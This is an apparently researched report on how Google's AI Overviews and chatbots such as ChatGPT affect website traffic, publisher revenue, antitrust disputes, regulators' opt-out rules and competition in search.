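Google said that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew's sample may well have been unusual, since only about 18% of its searches produced an Overview. But the queries were the participants' own, and a different mix would mostly affect how often Overviews appear. The experiments are less open to this objection because they compare people who differ only in whether they saw the AI features. It still applies in part because the experiments used volunteers. Agarwal and Sen found larger effects among people over 37 and people comfortable with AI tools, so websites would lose more clicks in a population with more of either group.

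Google also disputes how the Wikipedia study measures visits, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. The data does have limitations, because it combines visits from all outside search engines and omits articles with fewer than ten such visits in a month. However, Google accounts for about nine tenths of searches, and the researchers got nearly the same result when they changed how they filled in the missing numbers. An error in the data could explain the difference between languages only if it affected English more than German and French from May 2024 onwards.

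In its defence, Google said in 2025 that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had not observed significant drops in the total, as quoted in *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). This can be true even if Overviews reduce clicks. The experiments compare clicks with and without Overviews on the same day, while Google compares total clicks with those in an earlier period. If people make 20% more searches for unrelated reasons and Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16%, the total hardly changes, but websites still get fewer clicks than they would have without Overviews.

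Even if Overviews caused the increase of over 10% in searches that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported, the extra searches would not make up for the lost clicks. With 10% more searches at 0.37 clicks each, there would be 0.41 clicks per original search, still far below 0.62. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how often people searched, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% increase.

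Google's total could also stay stable while clicks shift between websites, for example if Reddit gained what news sites lost. Google has the records needed to show whether this has happened but has not published them. Its Search Console, a free tool for website owners, now reports how often a site's links appear in Overviews and AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal. That number alone cannot show whether clicks have shifted, because people can see a link without visiting the site.

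Agarwal and Sen tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, which is plausible because Overviews might satisfy only people who would have glanced at a page and left. They found no meaningful difference between people who saw Overviews and people who did not in how often they used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. The clicks that Overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as valuable as the rest. But the researchers did not measure purchases or subscriptions, and Google has said that people who click after seeing an Overview are more likely to buy.

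### Which websites lose most, and what it costs them

Websites that answer factual questions and used to appear first in the results lose the most clicks. In the experiment, the first result lost more clicks than the second, and the second more than the third. A site with many lower-ranked pages has fewer clicks to lose on each search. A well-known brand whose readers type its name into Google may also lose relatively few, because the experiment found no clear effect on searches for a particular website.

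Smaller publishers seem to have lost more search traffic than large ones. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* summarises figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Referrals from Google Search fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. These figures reflect every cause of the decline, including changes to Google's ranking, so they cannot show that Overviews hurt small sites more. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025 because they also get readers from other sources.

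Lost visits matter most to websites that depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues found display ads on well over half of the pages that Overviews cited. Neither experiment appears to have measured income, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used industry figures for ad prices and the number of ads on a page to make a rough estimate that a publisher earns $9 to $31 per thousand page views.

If a gardening site would otherwise receive a million visits a month from Google, losing 16% of them would mean 160,000 fewer visits and, at those rates, between $1,400 and $4,900 less revenue a month. The loss would be greater if visitors usually opened more than one page, or if some would have subscribed or bought something. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but its 100 million lost visits would be worth about $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month to a site with ads.

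Publishers have blamed falling search traffic for job cuts and for the sale of parts of their businesses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But Overviews arrived two thirds of the way through that period, so much of the decline may have happened before then. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, cited the "decimation of search traffic". No study has yet separated the effect of Overviews on jobs from that of other changes, such as weaker advertising or people reading news elsewhere.

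Researchers know even less about whether websites publish less as a result. Lower income gives owners less reason to write new pages, and volunteers may contribute less when fewer people read their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured neither effect. The closest evidence they cite concerns ChatGPT. After its launch, people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Views also fell more for popular Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers, but the evidence that people edited those articles less was weaker. But on Reddit, people wrote more comments after Overviews arrived. A discussion site can grow when links in Overviews bring in people who comment, whereas a publisher that pays its writers needs enough visits to cover their wages.

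## Whether publishers can refuse or be paid

Until 2026, a website could stay out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up visits from ordinary search as well. Liu reports that DMG Media told the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) this was "not commercially viable". Publishers that lost visits to AI Overviews therefore had no realistic way to withhold their pages, and little power to ask Google to pay for them.

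### Four ways to refuse

Website owners give crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt, which can name a crawler and list the pages it should not fetch. The file is a convention with no legal or technical force. Owners can also add tags to individual pages. Liu compares four controls:

| Control | Available from | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
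| Blocking Googlebot, or a "noindex" tag | Always | Yes | Pages disappear, or appear without a description |
| A tag that removes text snippets | Always | Yes | Listings lose their description and some clicks |
| Blocking Google-Extended | September 2023 | No | None |
| Search Console setting | August 31, 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews, so blocking it removes a site from both. Removing snippets is less drastic, but a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45% in a 2019 Google experiment that the CMA cites. Only 0.2% of the listings in Liu's data had no snippet.

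Website owners can block Google-Extended to keep their content out of the training of Google's Gemini models. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) reports that testimony in the US remedies trial revealed that Google still used pages from these sites for AI Overviews, though many owners could have expected the block to cover that use too. Google said the control applied to products of its AI lab, DeepMind, whereas AI Overviews belonged to the search division. Internal documents show that Google considered letting publishers withhold their pages from AI answers while staying in search, but decided against it.

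According to the same documents, respecting publishers' refusals would have removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of training text. A few large sites could account for much of that text, so the figure doesn't show that half of publishers had opted out, though Singh and Scott Morton infer this. They also cite a Reuters Institute study in which 79% of leading US news organisations had blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% had blocked Google-Extended. Publishers may have feared that blocking Google would lose them search traffic, or they may have blocked OpenAI more often because its crawler came first and ChatGPT was better known.

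Website owners can use a setting in Google's Search Console to remove a whole domain, subdomain or directory from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. They can't opt out of only some of these. Google says the setting takes effect within two days and doesn't affect ordinary search rankings. A site that opts out still loses any clicks it was getting from links in AI answers.

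### The argument that Google imposed a tie

Singh and Scott Morton, a lawyer and an economist at Yale, argue that Google broke US antitrust law by requiring publishers to supply content for AI answers in order to appear in its search results. Their argument is about Google's power as a buyer, which economists call monopsony. Google needs publishers' pages to build its search index, and no other search engine would send publishers as many visitors.

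Liu divides the claim into four steps:

1. Websites cannot do without Google Search.
2. Google gave them a place in it only if they also supplied content to AI Overviews.
3. This condition kept sites in AI Overviews that would otherwise have left.
4. Publishers therefore earned less, or rival AI companies were at a disadvantage because they had to pay for content that Google got free.

The court's finding of a monopoly supports the first step, and the list of controls documents the second. For the third, Singh and Scott Morton cite publishers' repeated demands for a way to opt out.

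A tie also requires two separate products. Singh and Scott Morton argue that supplying pages for a search index is separate from supplying them for AI, because publishers have sold AI rights separately to OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Amazon and Meta. For years, Google used pages only to build its index.

Google could answer that AI Overviews make search better for users. Singh and Scott Morton reply that benefits to users cannot excuse harm to suppliers. They cite a pay phone case in which an appeals court accepted harm to the owners of phone locations without proof of harm to callers. But they acknowledge that the Supreme Court considered both merchants and cardholders in its 2018 American Express case, and Google could argue that search likewise serves two groups.

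Another defence is efficiency. Google uses one index for its ordinary results and AI Overviews, and applying the same condition to every site spares it from bargaining with millions of them. This is a good reason not to negotiate a price with each site, but a weaker reason to deny sites an opt-out, which needs no negotiation. Google said in March 2026 that it was developing an opt-out, and by the end of August every site could use it.

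### Three dismissed lawsuits

US publishers have so far lost in court. Judge Amit Mehta, who also decided the main search case, first dismissed a suit by Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that he held they had sued too late, and that they lacked standing because they had not shown they took part in the market they accused Google of restraining.

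He also rejected the publishers' tying claim. Tying usually means that a customer who wants one product has to buy another. The publishers were instead describing "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", in words quoted by Press Gazette. He did not accept that Google Search and AI Overviews were separate products either.

The education company Chegg and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025. Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025) reports that Penske was the first major US publisher to take Google to court over AI summaries. Penske argued that Google would have to pay for the articles it summarises if it did not have its power in search. Google replied that neither company had alleged an agreement with Google, according to Whitford's *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal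 dealing in US AI search case* (2025).

Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. The companies had said they expected Google to send them visitors in return for free content, but "an expectation is not an agreement", he wrote, as quoted in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). Mehta expressed some sympathy for publishers and suggested the problem might be one for Congress or regulators. Both companies have appealed.

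*The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) argues that these rulings reject particular theories and leave room for a case about buyer power. That approach might avoid the judge's objection to the tie, because Google would be acquiring two things from publishers instead of selling one and acquiring another. But Google pays no money for the pages in its index, and if the traffic it sends is not part of an agreement, a court might doubt that Google is buying anything. It is also unclear how new the approach is, since Singh and Scott Morton had already described the Penske and Chegg suits as claims of illegal monopsony.

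### What regulators have done

In October 2025, Britain's CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. On June 3, 2026, it ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI. The order covers anyone who puts content on the web, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). It applies to training and grounding, both in Google Search and in other products such as Gemini. If a site opts out, Google may not respond by lowering its ranking or changing how its ordinary results look.

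Google also has to explain how it uses publishers' content, give them detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit it clearly and accurately. Several publishers wanted more, including separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A news publisher may feel it has to appear in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, yet want to stay out of AI Mode. The CMA was not convinced that finer controls were necessary, but it required Google to let site owners exclude individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google said it needed nine months for this, so the deadline is March 2027.

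Google began honouring the new setting for some UK site owners on June 17 and extended it to the rest of the world on August 31.

The European Commission opened an investigation, case AT.40983, in December 2025. According to Liu, it concerns whether publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews. Publishers can now refuse, but that does not settle whether Google broke the law earlier or owes them anything. EU law may suit publishers better than US law because, as Singh and Scott Morton explain, it prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or conditions, so the Commission could object to Google's terms themselves.

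### Almost no site left

The new setting let Liu test the third step of the tying claim. If the loss of search traffic had been keeping unwilling sites in AI Overviews, some of them should have left once Google removed that penalty. Liu compared about 22,000 sites that had blocked at least one AI crawler before August 31 with 180,000 sites that blocked none. Of the 22,000, 14,638 had blocked Google-Extended, and about 11,000 were publishers or news sites.

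Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in the top ten ordinary results but no longer appeared among an Overview's sources. The one confirmed case fits this pattern. Zyppy, which advises websites on search rankings, kept the setting on from September 1 to 29, and its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. In Liu's data, Overviews had cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 pages where it ranked in the top ten shortly before August 31, but on none of the 7 such pages during the trial.

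For the first week, Liu used records through September 7 from Serpstat, a search data company that keeps each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. If a frequently cited site had left on August 31, its newest citation would date from about that day. Of the 14,871 blockers with all 50 citations on record, more than 99.5% had one from September 6 or 7. Only ten had none from September 3 or later, and Overviews cited four of those again afterwards.

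A week is a short time for a publisher to make such a decision, so Liu also examined archived results pages for 129,057 search terms up to mid-November. Each term had two pages from before August 31 and one from after. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on at least 20 pages in a period, 1.3% and 0.4% had no Overview citations in the two periods before the change, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% in the two periods after it. The 2.4% was eight sites, six of which were cited again in the later period.

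Liu then followed the same sites on the same search terms. The citation rate fell from 45.0% to 44.4% for sites that blocked Google-Extended, and from 50.3% to 48.1% for sites that blocked nothing. If many blockers had left, their rate should have fallen more than the others', but it fell 1.6 points less. After adjusting for differences between sites, pages and rankings, Liu estimates that blockers gained 1.10 points relative to non-blockers.

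The blockers had already been gaining slightly before the setting existed, and allowing for that trend reduces the estimate to 0.30 points, with a margin of error from −0.86 to 1.46. Even the bottom of that range would be a small loss. Overviews had cited blockers about 43% of the time, so a loss of 0.86 points would mean about 2% of blockers had left, assuming non-blockers stayed.

These estimates limit the influence of very large sites. Without that limit, sites that blocked Google-Extended lost 2.60 points, mostly because of Amazon, Reddit and PubMed Central, an archive of medical research. Amazon's citation rate fell from 60% to 25% in the first week and had recovered only to 37% by November. But eBay and Home Depot, which did not block Google-Extended, fell as far as Amazon, so Google had probably changed how it picked sources for shopping searches.

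Reuters is the only large blocker that looks as if it may have opted out of Overviews. Of the 423 blockers Liu could follow individually, only Reuters had no citations in the later period. Overviews cited it on half of the pages where it ranked in September, but on none of 108 in November. Reuters has not said whether it used the opt-out setting. Another blocker's citations fell to zero before the setting existed and later recovered, so a site can disappear from Overviews without opting out. Overviews continued to cite Chegg and Penske's sites about as often as before.

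Blocking a training crawler is an imperfect sign that an owner wants to leave AI Overviews. Nearly two thirds of the Google-Extended blockers used a one-click option from Cloudflare, an internet services company, and may not have thought much about Google. But Liu also found no sign of withdrawal among the 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the block themselves. Liu's method could miss an owner who excluded only one directory or tried the setting for only a few weeks.

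Some site owners may also need more than eleven weeks to withdraw. In a sample of sites that block Google-Extended today, only about a quarter did so within eleven weeks of its launch. If owners adopted the new setting equally slowly, withdrawals would eventually be about four times as common as they are now, but still rare.

### Why staying does not show that the tie was harmless

The results suggest that most sites stayed in AI Overviews for reasons other than the search penalty. They do not show that publishers would have earned the same without the penalty. A seller who can walk away can get a better price, even without doing so. While refusing meant losing search traffic, Google had little reason to pay publishers to stay.

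Publishers may also stay in Overviews because a site that leaves on its own achieves little. Suppose ten gardening sites share equally all the clicks from searches about weeds. At the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 100 searches would bring the ten sites 62 clicks without an Overview and 37 with one, or 6.2 and 3.7 per site. About 8% of clicks go to links inside the Overview, so a site that left on its own would lose its share of those and fall to 3.4. The Overview would still appear, written from the other nine sites. If all ten left and Google had no other source, there would be no Overview and each site would get 6.2 clicks. Each site therefore does better by staying, even though all ten would gain from leaving together.

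Wolters Kluwer's legal blog article *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* predicted much of this. It argues that a publisher that opts out would not regain its lost traffic and would lose its citations to competitors. It also objects that sites remain in AI Overviews unless their owners opt out. As with search defaults, doing nothing is not good evidence that owners prefer the default, although many of the sites Liu studied had previously taken the trouble to block AI crawlers.

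### Licences and collective bargaining

Google has long paid for some content. It has licensing deals with Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow. But Singh and Scott Morton count fewer such deals for Google than for other AI companies. They attribute this to Google's crawler, which collects pages for AI from any publisher that wants to appear in search. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot offer as much search traffic in return, so they have more reason to pay.

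What publishers can charge for also depends on how a company uses their pages. AI companies need an article only once for training, and they have already collected most of the high-quality text on the open web. Grounding requires new pages every day, so Singh and Scott Morton see it as a new and continuing source of licensing income.

Google has begun a pilot that pays about 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Google chose whom to invite, and the publishers' names are not public. Reports of the payments appeared in September 2026, just after the opt-out became available worldwide. The timing fits the CMA's expectation that a right to refuse would strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but Google was also facing lawsuits and a European investigation,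 which could also explain the payments. Nobody can tell whether the opt-out raised the price without knowing how much Google pays.

A stronger bargaining position will help a newspaper with exclusive reporting, which Google cannot easily replace, more than a site that explains how to pull up dandelions, which has many competitors. Singh and Scott Morton consider several remedies that go further than an opt-out. One is an opt-in, which would require Google to get a publisher's permission before using its content for AI. Many sites might still agree for free if they feared that Google would cite their competitors instead.

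Collective bargaining addresses that fear more directly, because publishers could negotiate as a group and threaten to leave together. US antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree on a price, so the publishers would probably need an exemption. The group would also have to be large, because if an eleventh gardening site stayed outside it, Google could write its answer from that site's pages. Singh and Scott Morton also examine having a court or regulator set the rate. This would avoid millions of separate negotiations, but the court or regulator would have to decide what a page is worth to an AI answer. The CMA has said it will propose further measures if publishers need them to get a "fair exchange of value".

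Copyright could give publishers another way to demand payment. If using their pages to train models or write answers infringes copyright, Google would need a licence regardless of its power in search. Courts and lawmakers have not settled whether such use infringes, according to *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics.

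## Whether chatbots take searches away from Google

On November 2, 2026, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's work on the consumer version of ChatGPT, told journalists that the chatbot's search volume had reached about a fifth of Google's. This would make ChatGPT by far the largest alternative to Google in most countries, although it is not the default search engine in Safari or Chrome. But Google has not necessarily lost those searches. People may ask a chatbot things they would never have typed into a search box, and an answer can prompt them to look something up on Google.

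### How many searches ChatGPT handles

Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Fry described a search as anything people would once have taken to a search engine, but gave no figure for Google and no period or region. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes a narrower definition from Fry, under which a search is any question for which ChatGPT searches the web. This excludes requests that ChatGPT can answer from training, such as defining a word, even though people often use Google for these. It includes web searches that ChatGPT runs without being asked to.

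OpenAI's count therefore depends on how readily ChatGPT searches the web. The marketing software company Semrush found that the share of sessions with a web search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, MediaPost reports. A new model could double the number of searches even if users asked the same questions.

Other estimates start from the number of prompts. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, Stox compares ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025 with Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. Stox, who works for Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, counts 65% of the prompts as searches. PPC Land notes that OpenAI's own researchers count fewer of them as searches. Graphite, a marketing firm, counts 52%, which would lower Stox's estimate from 12% to about 9.5%. Ehsan also cites an estimate of 7.5% from seoClarity, another search marketing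 company.

The last column of this table assumes that Google receives 90 of every 100 ordinary searches and adds ChatGPT's searches to the total:

| Estimate | ChatGPT's volume relative to Google's | Google's share with ChatGPT included |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 20% | 76% |
| Ahrefs, all prompts | 18% | 77% |
| Ahrefs, search-like prompts | 12% | 81% |
| seoClarity | 7.5% | 84% |

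OpenAI's figure would require ChatGPT to have grown a lot since July 2025. A fifth of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches is 2.7 billion, more than the number of prompts ChatGPT received per day that month. Even if two thirds of prompts led to a web search, ChatGPT would now need about 4.1 billion prompts a day. That is possible for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, but Google's volume has grown too, so the number needed is higher.

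ChatGPT had probably passed Bing before Fry spoke. PPC Land puts Bing at an estimated 1.2 billion searches a day, compared with 1.6 billion for ChatGPT by Ahrefs' method. But OpenAI probably relies on Bing for much of its web search, alongside its own index, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge.

In February, Fortune (2026) described ChatGPT as losing consumers to Google's Gemini, with Grok, Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, also growing fast. One in five AI users had more than one app. Perplexity, an AI search start-up, had close to a billion queries a month when Fortune profiled its chief executive, about as many as Google handles in two hours. Gemini's growth complicates the comparison between chatbots and Google most, because someone who gives up Google Search for Gemini is still using a Google product.

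### How often ChatGPT sends people to websites

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records from Comscore, which tracks desktop browsing by a panel of US households. The records run from October 2024 to July 2025 and cover between 168,000 and 238,000 active households a month. They contain web addresses and times but not what people typed. During that period, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's web search to paying subscribers, then to anyone with a free account, and then, on February 5, 2025, to people without an account.

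Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. Within the same household, the gap between the two services was 29 percentage points, so differences in who uses them do not fully explain it. The share of ChatGPT sessions with an outside visit rose during the period from 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7%.

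A ChatGPT session can contain many questions, while a search query contains only one, so ChatGPT sends people to other sites even less often when measured per question. In July 2025, users with accounts visited another site after only 1.3% of their messages.

But many sessions involve no search, because people also use ChatGPT to write letters or code. If a third of sessions included a web search and all the visits came from those, the rate for those sessions would be about 16%, half of Google's. If only 15% of sessions included a search, the lowest share in Semrush's data, the rate would be 36%, slightly above Google's. The 5.4% is therefore useful for estimating how many readers websites can expect from ChatGPT across all its uses, but not for comparing an AI search with a Google search.

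The 5.4% may also be too low. It corresponds to about 22,000 sessions, yet Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT. Either those sessions led to nearly eight visits each, or the researchers could not match many of the visits to a session. Still, Stox also finds a very large difference, with Google sending websites 190 times as many visitors as ChatGPT.

The visitors that ChatGPT does send go to different kinds of sites than Google's do. Reference sites' share of referrals is 13.1 percentage points higher from ChatGPT than from Google, while the share is 15.7 points lower for social media sites and 27.5 points lower for sites that depend on advertising. A publisher that depends on advertising is therefore unlikely to recover from ChatGPT the traffic it loses from Google.

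### Searches after a household starts using ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues examined whether people who use ChatGPT search less elsewhere. They followed 45,386 households that were active in every month and counted their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

In one comparison, they took 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, meaning in at least three consecutive weeks. For each week after a household started, they compared the change in its searches with the change among households that would start later but had not done so yet. The table shows the estimated difference in searches per week:

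| Weeks since starting | All | Started before February 5 | Started on or after February 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | Not reported |
| Searches per week before starting | 35.3 | 37.2 | 34.3 |

After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches rose at first, then fell. After 20 to 30 weeks, it made 13.8 fewer searches a week than before it started, a drop of 39%.

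Google searches fell sooner among households that started using ChatGPT after its web search became available to everyone. This suggests that web search makes a chatbot a closer substitute for Google. But a statistical test showed that the groups' search trends already differed before they started using ChatGPT. The researchers also chose their method for comparing the groups after trying alternatives, and they call this result exploratory.

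The larger problem is self-selection. These households chose to use ChatGPT, and they may have done so because something in their lives had changed. Someone who starts looking for a job, for example, may use both Google and ChatGPT heavily for a month, then find work and need neither. Their Google searches would fall even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them.

The rise in the first four weeks looks like a burst of this kind. The later fall is harder to explain that way, because searches dropped well below their starting level. The researchers found no clear sign that the burst had already begun in the weeks before people took up ChatGPT, which would have made the starting level unusually high. Self-selection could still account for part of the 39%, for instance if people turned to ChatGPT when they had already grown tired of searching.

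### When everyone gained access to ChatGPT's web search

To avoid self-selection, Shi and colleagues used the change on February 5, because OpenAI, not its users, chose the date. They studied 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account and gained web search that day. They compared these with 429 households that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT, so both groups already had some interest in AI.

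Over the next 25 weeks, ChatGPT use rose relative to the comparison group, but the estimated change in ordinary searches was 0.00 a week. The margin of error is about 3.7 searches a week in either direction, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect.

The effect also varied with how much a household already searched. Households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week cut them by 3.7, or 36%. Heavier searchers made an estimated 2.9 more, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The researchers suggest that the groups differed because they search for different things. Before the change, heavier searchers more often used search engines to reach social media, and a written answer can't replace watching a video or joining a discussion. Lighter searchers more often went to online tools, such as maths solvers, whose work ChatGPT can do.

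The 36% is hard to interpret because the lighter searchers had only 0.11 more recorded ChatGPT sessions a week, which means they made about 34 fewer searches for each extra session. This could be partly because ChatGPT answered more of their questions in conversations they would have had anyway. The records also miss most conversations by people without accounts, who are the group compared here, so their use of ChatGPT probably grew by more than the data show.

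The overall result of zero and the 39% fall can both be right because they measure different things. The 39% is the change after people start using a chatbot, which includes the effects of whatever led them to start. The zero is the effect of adding web search to a chatbot they already used. By February, these households might already have been using the chatbot for the searches it could easily replace. If Gemini users were also searching less, comparing the two groups would miss the decline they shared.

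Both comparisons cover only computers. According to Graphite, 75% of US chatbot sessions take place in mobile apps. Someone who stops searching on a laptop and asks ChatGPT on a phone instead would appear in Comscore's records only as searching less.

### Earlier studies and Google's continued growth

Studies of earlier years disagree on whether chatbots reduce searches. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, found a significant fall in searches among people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. They followed 2,041 users of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, and saw no change for the first five months, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. These users came from a panel of more than a million people, so they were unusually early adopters. ChatGPT did not yet have its search feature, which suggests that a chatbot can replace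 some searches without one.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used Comscore data from 2019 to 2024. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, it found that people searched more for a short time after they started using chatbots, and it suggests that chatbots and search can complement each other.

These studies could differ because they measured at different times. Shi and colleagues found that searches rose and then fell in the same households, so researchers who emphasise the first weeks will see chatbots adding to search, while those who follow people for half a year will see chatbots replacing it. But all three studies depend at least partly on people who chose when to start using chatbots, so a change in what those people needed could produce the same sequence each time.

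Google's queries and search revenue were both still growing in the third quarter of 2026. Graphite finds no downward trend in visits to Google and concludes that chatbots have enlarged the market.

Yet total searches can grow even if chatbots replace some of them. At the peak in Shi and colleagues' data, about 8% of households visited a chatbot in a given month. If each of them had cut its searches by 39%, and they had previously searched as much as other households, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%, which ordinary growth could easily offset. If a third of households now did the same, the loss would be 13%, which would be much easier to notice. Google's count also includes queries in AI Mode, most of which the company describes as additional, so the count can rise while people make fewer ordinary searches.

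### How chatbots reach people without the default

Google's contracts cover address bars and search widgets, but a person who opens the ChatGPT app uses neither. Graphite estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide takes place in mobile apps. Chatbots can therefore bypass Google's defaults on phones, where its hold on ordinary search is strongest.

Neeva, the search engine that closed within four years, also had mobile apps. ChatGPT may have done better because it gave people a reason unrelated to search to install it, whereas Neeva asked them to replace a search engine they already had. By Graphite's count, 48% of prompts are for tasks such as writing, or for self-expression. Someone who already has the app open to draft a letter can ask it about weeds without choosing a new search engine. ChatGPT's growth is thus evidence that a sufficiently different product can get past Google's defaults,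 but it is weaker evidence that a company with only better search results could do the same.

Chatbot companies have also tried to get closer to being the default. Apple built ChatGPT into its voice assistant, Siri, in December 2024. Perplexity and OpenAI released their own browsers, Comet and Atlas, in 2025. Both companies can make their own service the default in their browser, as Google can in Chrome, but they still have to persuade people to install the browser. People who never reconsider their search engine are unlikely to look for a new browser.

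Google is trying to give people no reason to leave for a chatbot. In May 2026 it redesigned its search box to accept longer questions, pictures and files. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) thinks Google wins if people believe they needn't go elsewhere for AI answers. Being the default search engine helps, because people who type a question into the address bar get an AI Overview before they think of opening another app.

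### Advertising and the queries that pay for search

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in AI search dystopian, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman On Challenging Google With AI Search*. ChatGPT now carries ads. These had consisted of names, logos and links, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add pictures of sponsored products. Fry says the ads have not reduced use of ChatGPT. This is believable, because removing ads from Bing did not make Bing more popular in the field experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

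Within 200 days, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, Fry said. Google's search business takes in that much in about a day and a half. If ChatGPT really has a fifth of Google's search volume, Google earns roughly fifty times as much from ads per search. Chatbots have other income, mainly from subscriptions. Perplexity was earning about $100 million a year from subscriptions, sponsored follow-up questions and fees from companies that build on its technology, but was still losing money.

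ChatGPT's income may be lower because it receives few questions with commercial value, or because its advertising business is new. The reason matters to Google because about four fifths of its queries have no commercial intent. In a hypothetical case, a person makes 1,000 searches a year, 200 of them with ads, and brings Google $50. If a chatbot took 200 of those searches at random, Google would lose $10. If it took only questions like the capital of Peru, Google would lose nothing directly. If it took all the searches with ads, Google would lose the whole $50.

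The limited evidence on shopping is mixed. Sites where people complete transactions make up a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. But after ChatGPT's web search opened to everyone, visits from ordinary search engines to consumer brands' websites fell by an estimated 27% among households that gained access. That would be a serious loss for Google if the estimate were reliable, but it only just passes a lenient statistical test, and another method gives a smaller estimate that is indistinguishable from zero.

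Google's accounts also leave it unclear whether chatbots are taking searches away. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. Rijo reports that clicks on Google's ads rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Losing shoppers to chatbots would cause such a slowdown, but so would the lower income from AI Mode, which Google gives as part of the reason.

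A chatbot can also reduce what Google earns from a search without taking the search away. Someone might spend an hour asking ChatGPT which lawnmower suits a small garden, then type the name of the chosen model into Google to find a shop. Google would still sell an ad on that search, but only shops selling that model would have much reason to bid for it. With fewer bidders, the price of a click would tend to fall.

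## Smaller search engines and the case for using them

Someone who wants to leave Google without moving to a chatbot can use one of several smaller search engines. Most of them depend on Google or Microsoft for results, because few companies crawl the whole web. Brave (2026), which sells access to its own index, says the only others of similar scale in the West are Google's and Bing's. Mojeek, a small British engine, has also spent two decades building its own crawler and index. Mojeek (2026) argues that an engine that repackages another company's results is not a real alternative, because any change in the supplier's prices or algorithms affects every engine that buys from it.

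### Where the results and the money come from

DuckDuckGo gets most of its web links from Bing and adds results from its own crawler and from specialised sources, according to Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?*. Startpage shows Google's results and ads unchanged. Kagi merges results from Brave, Mojeek, Yandex and others with its own index of small websites. Ecosia used both Google and Bing before it developed an index with the French engine Qwant, as heise online's *Ecosia and Qwant launch web search via European index* reports.

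| Engine | Index | Income | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | Own | Advertising, sales of results | 2.46 billion searches in July 2026 |
| Mojeek | Own | Includes licences to other engines | – |
| DuckDuckGo | Mixed, mostly Bing | Advertising | 1.73% of US search visits, January–September 2026 |
| Ecosia | Mixed, partly own | Advertising | 0.12% of US search visits, February 2026 |
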